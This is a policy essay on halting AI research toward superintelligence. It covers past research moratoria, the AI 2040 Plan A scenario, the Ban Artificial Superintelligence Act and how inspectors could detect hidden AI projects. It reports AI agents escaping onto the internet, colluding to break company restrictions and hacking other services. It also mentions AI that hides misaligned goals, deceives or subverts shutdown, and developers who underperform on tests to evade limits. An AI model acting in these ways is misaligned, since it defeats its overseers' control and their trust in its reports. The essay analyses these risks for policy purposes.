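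But the more worried government might still race if it expected its rival to build superintelligence anyway. Staying out would then be worth −2.8, with an 80% chance of losing the race and a 20% chance that everyone dies. Racing with even odds of winning would be worth more unless the race raised the risk of catastrophe above 28%. So even two worried governments may keep racing if neither trusts the other to stop.

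The compute needed to match a model also falls severalfold each year, but developers can catch up only after someone else has built the model. A halt is therefore easier to maintain before the first superintelligence exists than after, and it gets harder with every advance that developers publish in the meantime.

### What governments have held back

Lovely answers that technology advances only because people develop it. They do so under powerful pressures, but he says they have shaped those pressures before.

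Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite existing regulation as evidence that governments can hold a technology back in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Private companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. The United States strictly regulates drugs, housing and dozens of other industries, and every state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't endorsing all of this regulation. They think much of it is harmful, and they believe that the US drug regulator causes more deaths than it prevents.

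Like the MIRI draft, the ban they want would leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone and allow exceptions for medical AI that avoids "dangerous generality". How much else could continue would depend on how well governments could check that nobody was using AI chips to develop more capable AI. They also argue that superintelligence would benefit nobody because it would kill everyone.

Their examples refute the claim that useful technology always advances, but most of them concern a single country. In the United States, no nuclear reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, partly because of regulation. China and other countries kept building reactors, which did little to threaten American security. But a government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power will worry a great deal about being the only one to stop.

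### Joy, Kurzweil and how much to give up

The modern debate about giving up dangerous research began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired (2000). Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because people might need only knowledge to cause mass destruction. Governments had developed most nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, which Joy thought would make people more eager to pursue them. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies by limiting their search for certain kinds of knowledge.

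Joy drew on the history of the atomic bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos started work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy thought this was largely because of momentum. In 1946 the United States proposed at the United Nations to put nuclear work under an international agency. The proposal failed, and three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

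The philosopher Max More replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that the world had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that many people badly need, and thought that trying to force them to stop would be a "frightening dystopia".

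The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril* that nobody can abandon a field as broad as nanotechnology, because it results from a trend towards smaller devices that many projects pursue for different reasons. He thought a country that tried would ruin its economy and drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers could, for example, agree never to build devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. They could also design any self-copying device to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, which could refuse to send them.

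A targeted halt on AI research follows Kurzweil's approach. In his example, an engineer can tell from a device's design whether it carries the instructions for copying itself, but an engineer can't tell from a language model's design which abilities it will have.

### Four selective halts in biology

Biologists have tried several times to stop only specific kinds of research. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Other genetic research continued. No law required scientists to comply, but they apparently did until February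 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. Commercial interest soon put pressure on the guidelines. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the clones. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience showed that most of the work was safe. Revised versions still govern recombinant DNA research, which became the basis of a large industry.

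The second halt concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily transmitted through the air between mammals. Surveillance of viruses and most vaccine work continued. The NIH enforced the pause through its grants, so the pause did not bind privately funded laboratories or other countries. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten.

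Officials also had to guess in advance what an experiment would produce. In 2016, the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project that combined parts of bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, a decision critics still dispute. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review, which examined only a few projects. In May 2025, an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The White House missed its 120-day deadline for that policy.

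The halt on heritable genome editing has a much clearer boundary. Scientists may edit cells in a patient's body, and in some countries they may edit embryos in the laboratory, but they may not start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. By 2020, at least 75 countries prohibited this, a few with exceptions. Since 2015, the US Congress has prevented the country's drug regulator from considering applications to try it. Meanwhile, treatments that make edits patients can't pass on to their children have advanced, and in 2023 regulators approved the first one based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease.

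One scientist is known to have broken the rule. He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls in China, and a third edited child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other births of edited children are known, but there is still pressure to pursue embryo editing. In 2025 the start-up Preventive announced $30 million for research into whether it can be made safe.

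The most recent halt is on mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and life uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed, so immune systems might not recognise it and its natural enemies might be unable to digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells, called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria and on funders not to pay for them. They wanted work on individual mirror-image molecules to continue, because these could make long-lasting drugs.

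The restraint is mostly voluntary, and nobody appears to have violated it. But it has hardly been tested, since mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away when the scientists made their appeal. At meetings in 2025, they disagreed about how early to stop, including whether anyone should make a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins.

### A treaty that the Soviet Union broke

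The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows research for medicine and defence. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then greatly expanded its weapons programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat's scientists made dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the kind of work that Berg and his colleagues had asked scientists to postpone.

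In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other countries learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. The programme was therefore able to run for nearly two decades while Soviet diplomats publicly defended the treaty.

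### How AI research compares

The table compares these cases with the research that might lead to superintelligence.

| Research | Commercial value when stopped | Cost | Visibility to outsiders | Substitutes | Clarity of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Small, but large within a few years | Low | Low until publication | Safer experiments | Fairly clear |
| Gain-of-function research | Small | Moderate | Moderate, through grants | Partial, such as weakened viruses | Blurred, since it depends on expected results |
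| Heritable genome editing | Small | Low for a fertility clinic | Low until a birth becomes public | Embryo screening for most couples | Clear |
| Mirror bacteria | None known | High | Moderate | Mirror-image molecules | Clear at a living cell, disputed before it |
| Soviet biological weapons | None, but military value | High, though affordable for a state | Low | Other weapons | Blurred, since it depends on purpose |
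| Research towards superintelligence | Enormous | Very high at the frontier, lower for algorithms | High for large data centres, low for algorithms | Partial, from narrow AI and existing models | Blurred for general-purpose models |

None of the biological halts had to restrain a major industry. Scientists gave up some interesting experiments, but few people lost money, and most patients had alternatives. The halts may have held partly for that reason, so they are weak evidence that a halt would hold if it restrained companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The insulin episode came after the moratorium, when there was money to be made, and the rules only had to make profitable work safer, not stop it.

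The number of violations a halt can tolerate also matters. People reasonably regard the halt on heritable genome editing as a success even though He Jiankui broke it, because his experiment affected three children and nobody else had to follow him. A single successful violation of a halt on superintelligence might defeat its purpose.

A compute cap would target something more visible than any of the biological halts did, because training a frontier model still takes huge data centres. He Jiankui, by contrast, needed little more than a fertility clinic, a few colleagues and standard laboratory supplies. Research on algorithms needs far less equipment than training, so compliance with rules on it would probably be about as hard to check as compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention was.

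### A delay by agreement

Kokotajlo and his colleagues believe that an agreement could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it for good. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario they describe as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

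The two governments first declare where their AI chips are and pause all new training. After long negotiations, they let companies train more capable models in data centres that both sides monitor. Both countries raise the permitted level of ability at the same time, and developers must publish almost everything about their research except the finished models. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause again, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The plan therefore halts runaway self-improvement but lets much other AI research continue.

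In his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that its creators do not rely on a permanent stop, because agreements end. The American–Russian nuclear treaties START and New START lasted decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of surviving ten years but only an 8% chance of surviving fifty.

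Someone might also build superintelligence in secret. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and estimates that a hidden project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade. That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If superintelligence takes as much computing as all of today's AI chips can do in a year, the hidden project would need 67 years if its methods never improved. It would need about ten years if they became 1.35 times as efficient each year, and only about four if they became three times as efficient each year. Like the MIRI team, Alexander also expects that training will eventually need so little computing that it could be hidden, perhaps within a few decades.

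These reasons make a permanent halt unlikely but do not rule it out. The plan sets no deadline, and Rodriguez and Cox note that it allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's creators as sympathetic to a simpler alternative, in which everyone first stops making frontier AI more capable. They fear that even a well-run version could collapse within a decade or so. This fear also counts against their own plan, because it needs the same two governments to keep cooperating while AI becomes more powerful.

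If they are right, a delay mainly provides time to find mistakes. Kokotajlo expects developers to need several attempts, some of which may mean starting again with a different design. An AI that knows its goals differ from its makers' may also hide this until it is too late to correct. He thinks a few months would not be enough, and even a decade probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that very large numbers of trustworthy AI researchers, working at a hundred times human speed, could solve the problem in a few years.

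A delay would also give other people time to adapt. Institutions could respond to the loss of jobs, more companies and countries could reach the frontier, and the public would better understand what the most powerful systems can do.

However, a delay can do harm if it ends suddenly. The world would keep building chips, and Kokotajlo estimates that a renewed race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before the deal. To limit this, the scenario has China build its new data centres in Canada while the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal fails, the host and its ally move in, and the owner destroys the chips to keep them from a rival. The two governments may refuse to put their most valuable machines within each other's reach.

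The project's members put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do. He defends the plan because he considers every alternative worse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any terms would suit both the United States and China. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which the United States is likely to refuse. China would also see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

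That objection is serious, because countries that share a fear of AI can still disagree about what each should give up. It applies less to a delay that begins in one country. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. If Chinese developers depend on American progress as much as he believes, this would slow both countries for a while before they agreed on anything.

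## Writing the halt into law and checking that it is kept

A halt that begins in the United States needs a law, and Congress already has a bill that would impose one in part. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and The Standard reports that Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. The Act would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with certain precursor capabilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, so only part of the Act is a targeted halt.

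The sponsors were responding to a summer in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control. Senator Bernie Sanders's office reports in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained access to four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety staff, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders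 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### How the definition changed in three weeks

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill's introduction. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. Their 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The table compares both definitions with the Future of Life Institute's petition, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, and with Miotti's September description.

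| Definition | Level | Breadth | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Sponsors, 3 September | Matches or exceeds humans, or is easy to modify so that it does | A broad range of domains or tasks | A system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts |
| Sponsors, 23 September | Exceeds humans | Most domains | A system that can destroy or disempower humanity also counts |
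| Miotti | Can outcompete humanity | Not specified | Fully autonomous, and beyond any human's control |

The September 3 wording would have banned any system about as good as people at a wide range of work, and so most of what researchers call AGI. The later wording appears to allow human-level AI, but it is very close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's stated goal might therefore be illegal under either version.

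The later definition also does not mention modification. Mentioning it would have mattered if a developer kept a model just below the legal limit, knowing that customers could push it over with a short program or some extra training.

Neither definition specifies which humans the system has to exceed. A model might be better than the average adult in 90 fields out of 100, better than a typical specialist in 40, and better than the best living expert in 5. It would count as superintelligent when compared with average adults, but would fall well short of superintelligence when compared with specialists or the best experts.

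The number of domains also depends on how the regulator divides them. If the regulator recognises 20 domains and a model exceeds humans in 11, the model counts as superintelligent. But if five of those 11 are branches of mathematics and programming, and the regulator treats them as one domain, the model exceeds humans in 7 of 16 and is legal. Congress could settle the matter by naming the tests, but developers would then know which scores to stay below.

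The clause about destroying or disempowering humanity is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could do either. An inspector could measure related abilities, such as taking over a simulated computer network, but would have to guess what those abilities would together allow the system to do in the real world.

### Banning the steps before superintelligence

The ban on precursor capabilities is meant to stop systems before they reach that point. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and using a system only inside a company would count as deploying it.

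The first ability on the list is automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sponsors' announcement of 3 September also named subverting shutdown commands as an ability they wanted to ban.

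The list combines a targeted halt with ordinary controls on misuse, and a legislator could support either without the other. Automated AI research could lead to superintelligence fairly directly, whereas a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon is dangerous but doesn't bring superintelligence noticeably closer.

### The pause, the penalties and other countries

The pause applies to general advanced AI, which the House bill defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The bill counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so developers couldn't avoid the limit by switching to integer arithmetic. 1,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about four months, based on the MIRI team's figures for chip speed. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold each year.

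During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune systems above the threshold, or deploy any they had not yet released. Customers could keep using released systems that the precursor ban did not cover. Read literally, though, the rule against modification would also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault.

According to The Standard, the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had established the required rules, so a slow start by the government would prolong the pause rather than weaken it. An administration that disliked the law would have a reason to staff the department quickly, while one that wanted to stop AI altogether could leave posts empty. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get the department's final approval before releasing it to the public.

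Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could be forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The domestic measures would apply even without such agreements. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Export controls could slow foreign developers by denying them chips, but they provide no way to verify that another country has stopped its research.

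### Three systems under the bill

Comparing specific systems helps show how far the Act would reach. The frontier model in this comparison is Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's general-purpose model from April 2026. The coding assistant runs on gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI has published for anyone to download and which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

The biomedical model is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released in 2025. It learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of adjustable numbers multiplied by the number of pieces of data. Evo 2 has 40 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so

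6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

operations, less than a quarter of the bill's threshold.

| Clause | Claude Mythos Preview | Coding assistant | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds humans in most domains | Arguable, depending on which humans | No | No |
| Can destroy or disempower humanity | No evidence that it can | No | No |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Probably | Possibly | No |
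| Can hack into computers | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Can help design weapons | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Can deceive humans | Yes, if one convincing falsehood is enough | Yes, on the same reading | No |
| Can modify its own functions | Possibly, with access to its own software | Possibly, with the same access | No |
| Pause above 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |

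The clause on hacking clearly covers Mythos Preview, which took over an entire simulated company network in the AI Security Institute's tests. Its ability to speed up AI research is almost as clear. By September, Anthropic's Claude models were automating part of the company's research and development on models, in the ordinary sense of the word, since they led 26% of it. The Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction, under human supervision.

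The coding assistant is harder to classify because the word "greatly" has no fixed meaning. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Any useful coding assistant therefore accelerates AI research somewhat. Congress could set a numerical limit, such as doubling the pace of research. But METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so even an expert team with the company's cooperation could not have been certain whether the company had exceeded that limit.

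The bill's test also concerns what a system can do, regardless of who uses it. A coding assistant that a bank uses only to maintain its payment software would be illegal if it could greatly accelerate research at an AI laboratory. Because the ban covers possession, anyone who had downloaded the underlying model could be breaking the law, even without running it.

The only real question about Evo 2's legality is whether it helps people make biological weapons. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked. Such viruses are harmless to people and may help treat infections. The Arc Institute had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, although anyone can train the published model further. Evo 2 would probably be legal if a court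 required substantial help with an actual weapon. A ban on any help at all might cover AlphaFold too, since the shape of a toxin is useful to someone who wants to alter it.

### Whether the bill would outlaw AI already in use

Del Schlangen argued in Reason on 19 November that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories develop today. His best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in a press release that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill lists both among the traits it bans.

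He is right about the frontier model, Mythos Preview, because it has at least one of the traits on any reasonable reading and the Act forbids possessing it. He is right about coding assistants only if courts read "greatly accelerate" or "deceive" broadly. The complaint hardly applies to narrow systems such as GraphCast, which have none of the traits.

Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is less persuasive, because governments already forbid people to keep explosives without a licence, even if no one has been hurt. But those laws work because people can tell what an explosive is, and Schlangen points out that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

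His complaint about criminal penalties is more serious. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and in American law recklessness broadly means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Every developer now knows that a banned trait can appear without deliberate training, as hacking did in Mythos Preview. A prosecutor could therefore argue that anyone who trains a stronger general-purpose model is ignoring a known risk that it will have a banned trait.

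Sanders and Casar have not treated the effect on existing AI as a mistake. When they introduced the bill, Casar said it would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", such as AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". He evidently wants to stop some things that AI can already do. But his description is narrower than the clause Reason quotes, which also covers AI that greatly accelerates human researchers. If he meant only the replacement of humans, Congress could remove the words about acceleration, and the clause would then not cover most coding assistants.

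They also answer that the bill leaves most AI alone. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. The pause would leave most AI alone, including Evo 2 and AlphaFold, but the precursor ban covers any system, however small, that has one of the listed traits.

The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. If removal worked, a company could keep its model and lose only the banned ability. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers can do this for specific biological knowledge if they filter the training data from the start. Removing the ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because that ability draws on the same programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for.

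### Critics who want no ban at all

Some critics oppose a ban no matter how Congress words it. In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) argues that no technical, scientific or legal definition can show when a model has become superintelligent, and that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving altogether. He would instead apply existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft to AI, and amend them where necessary. He also doubts that China would respect a ban.

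Raus's point about definitions is a real problem for the bill, but enforcing existing laws is a weak substitute. A court can fine a company after its agents break into another company's computers, but if a system could disempower humanity, there might be no court left to hear the case. His plan is therefore adequate only if people could recover from the harms superintelligence would cause, and the bill's sponsors deny that they could.

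*Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), published by the technology think tank ITIF before the bill existed, makes a similar case. It calls today's AI "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" and prefers incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems over a ban. The incidents of summer 2026 weakened the claim that AI is not an autonomous threat, because OpenAI's agents pursued a plan that nobody at the company had approved. They also strengthened the case for monitoring, which doesn't require agreement on what superintelligence is.

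Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he favours "a more measured approach". Sanders has dismissed the charge of alarmism, saying it would be worse for a father and grandfather like him to be "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Casar argues against trusting companies to restrain themselves, saying that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

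### Why the definition is so hard to get right

If Congress defines superintelligence narrowly, developers can avoid the definition. A company could stop training just short of the limit and leave the last step to its customers. It could also train two models, each better than people in slightly less than half of all domains, and sell software that sends each question to the better one. Neither model alone would count as superintelligent, but the two together would. Companies also have a reason not to get the best possible scores on a test that could make their product illegal.

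A broad definition closes these gaps but also bans harmless systems. Suppose developers train 200 powerful models in a year, and two of them could lead to superintelligence. A broad test that catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the rest would flag about 42 models, about 40 of them harmless. A narrow test that catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about three models and would probably miss one dangerous model. These figures are invented, but reducing one kind of error increases the other unless the test measures the danger more accurately.

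Critics and campaigners often disagree about whether it is worse to ban a harmless model or to miss a dangerous one, rather than about how the test works. Someone who believes that one superintelligent system could kill everyone will accept wrongly banning 40 models to stop it. But those 40 models include much of the AI that supporters of a targeted halt promised to leave alone, and a broad enough definition would turn the targeted halt into a general pause.

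Lawmakers can lessen the problem by making a positive test lead to an inspection instead of a ban, since forty unnecessary inspections are far easier to accept than forty unnecessary bans. If a model showed a precursor capability, the law could require the company to let inspectors in, protect the model from theft, and wait before using it in research, as Amodei proposes for models that advance the frontier. Congress could then reserve the ban and the prison terms for systems that fail the inspection. The department's approval process could do much of this, but as the sponsors describe it, final approval comes before public release. A company could already have used the system internally by then, so inspectors would have to come earlier.

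### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to lead efforts towards an international ban. Sanders and Casar introduced theirs two weeks later. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI supports Sobel's bill, calls it the first such bill in the world and says it has cross-party support.

The international duty probably matters more than the domestic one. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, an important developer based in London, but its American parent company could move the work to California.

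Like the American sponsors, British legislators would have to choose a definition. Miotti describes superintelligence as autonomous systems that no human can control, and a ban on such systems would leave almost all current AI legal. But a regulator could convincingly prove that nobody could control a system only after people had lost control of it. A workable definition would have to cover systems that people could not be confident of controlling, and the drafters would have to decide how much confidence is enough and who has to prove it.

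### Where the bills stand

Neither American bill has become law. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce the Act under new bill numbers, and it would start again in committee. They could correct the wording when they reintroduce it, and Casar has already proposed a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress.

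The bill was unlikely to pass from the start in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has said of superintelligence that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, and the bill would require something close to such licensing. Until his term ends in January 2029, the bill needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

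Some supporters think that is too late. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wrote that action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The article also cites computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

Sobel's bill is also unlikely to become law. Bills from members outside the government rarely pass unless ministers give them time for debate, and those that haven't passed by the end of the parliamentary session lapse.

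### How an inspector could find forbidden research

Even a perfectly worded ban would need someone to check that laboratories obey it. Forbidden AI research leaves traces mainly because it needs computers to test ideas and people who know how to advance the state of the art.

Computers used for large-scale AI work are easy to find. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a ban would not need to be particularly invasive today, because cutting-edge AI requires enormous numbers of specialised chips and huge amounts of electricity. This is convincing for training runs, but much less so for the research that makes training more efficient. By Barnett's count, the published experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, which a single H100 chip could perform in about eleven hours at the speed the MIRI team assumes.

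However, developers usually confirm a new method on larger models before they trust it. A test with 10²³ operations would occupy 16 H100s for ten weeks, and 16 H100s is the most that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep without monitoring. Inspectors therefore have a fair chance of finding a laboratory while it is confirming a discovery, but very little chance before then.

Researchers' behavior can reveal a secret project even when inspectors can't detect its computers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. An inspector could look for similar signs in AI, such as well-known researchers who stop publishing or who leave for the same unknown company. Governments could also protect people who report violations. After the Cold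 War, the United States and other countries paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, which made them less likely to sell their skills. A similar fund for AI researchers would cost little compared with what companies spend on chips.

Large secret projects are also difficult to keep secret. If a project has n people and each has a probability q of exposing it in a given year, the probability that it remains secret for t years is

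(1 − q)^(n × t)

If each of the 50 people on a secret project has a 2% chance per year of revealing it, the project has only about a 5% chance of staying secret for three years. This calculation assumes that people decide independently and can safely speak to someone outside. Neither was true of the huge Soviet biological weapons programme, which stayed secret for nearly two decades. Watching people is therefore a much better way to check on companies in open societies than on a determined dictatorship.

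Automated research weakens both signals. If AI does most of the work, five people may be enough for a project that once needed fifty. If each person still has a 2% chance per year of revealing the project, the probability that it stays secret for three years rises from 5% to 74%. AI agents can also choose experiments more carefully, so the same discovery needs fewer tests. The agents need chips, but a data centre where a thousand of them improve a training method looks from outside like one where they write software for customers.

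An inspector would therefore have to examine a company's internal records of which models it ran, for which teams and with what instructions. METR's study of Anthropic suggests this could be hard, since even researchers the company had invited got only limited access and remained unsure how much AI had sped up its work. Inspectors with legal powers could demand more access, and they would have an easier question to answer if the law simply prohibited a particular use of a particular model. They would also need records that AI agents couldn't alter. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its own agents had got onto the internet and worked together to break its restrictions, so a company can honestly but wrongly report that it has obeyed the rules.

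Governments could probably use existing methods to verify that nobody in a cooperating country is training a model on thousands of chips. If they had inspectors inside the few frontier companies, they could also check fairly well whether new models are doing AI research there. They could not reliably detect a handful of people testing training methods on a few machines, or someone running a downloaded model as a research agent at home. The research restrictions in Article VIII of the MIRI draft would therefore be much harder to check than the draft's limits on training. A ban would still discourage this research by ending public funding, publication and open recruitment, even if inspectors missed most violations.

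### How governments could lose the chance

Every improvement in algorithms makes a later ban harder to enforce. *Why a research ban?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, warns that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become onerous and still fail sooner. It concludes that research into more efficient algorithms has to stop too, although no law can stop scientists from thinking about them.

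A fixed threshold becomes less effective the longer the Act is delayed. If the Act had to wait for a new president, it could not take effect until about 25 months after December 2026. With algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would by then achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. At a tenfold yearly gain, it would achieve what takes more than 10²⁷. Congress could set a lower threshold, but the law would then cover many more companies, including some that have never had to deal with a regulator.

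Publishing a model is another way to lose control, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. If a company publishes a model capable of AI research before a ban takes effect, the ban has to restrain everyone who has a copy and enough chips to run it, rather than just that company.

A government may also become unwilling to act while it still has the means. Once hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on frequent updates to general-purpose models, even a short pause becomes expensive, and the companies that would lose most from it have more money to fight it. If AI agents do most of the work inside laboratories, fewer employees will understand the research well enough to warn anyone about it. The government might also need the companies' models to inspect those companies.

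Political support for a halt can grow while the practical means of enforcing it shrink. Legislators in Washington and London proposed their bans within weeks of the summer's incidents, and Miotti says the resignation of the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone, alerted lawmakers all over the world. A worse incident might win the Act the votes it now lacks. But if thousands of people had already copied the model involved, the Act's threshold and inspectors would come too late to contain it.
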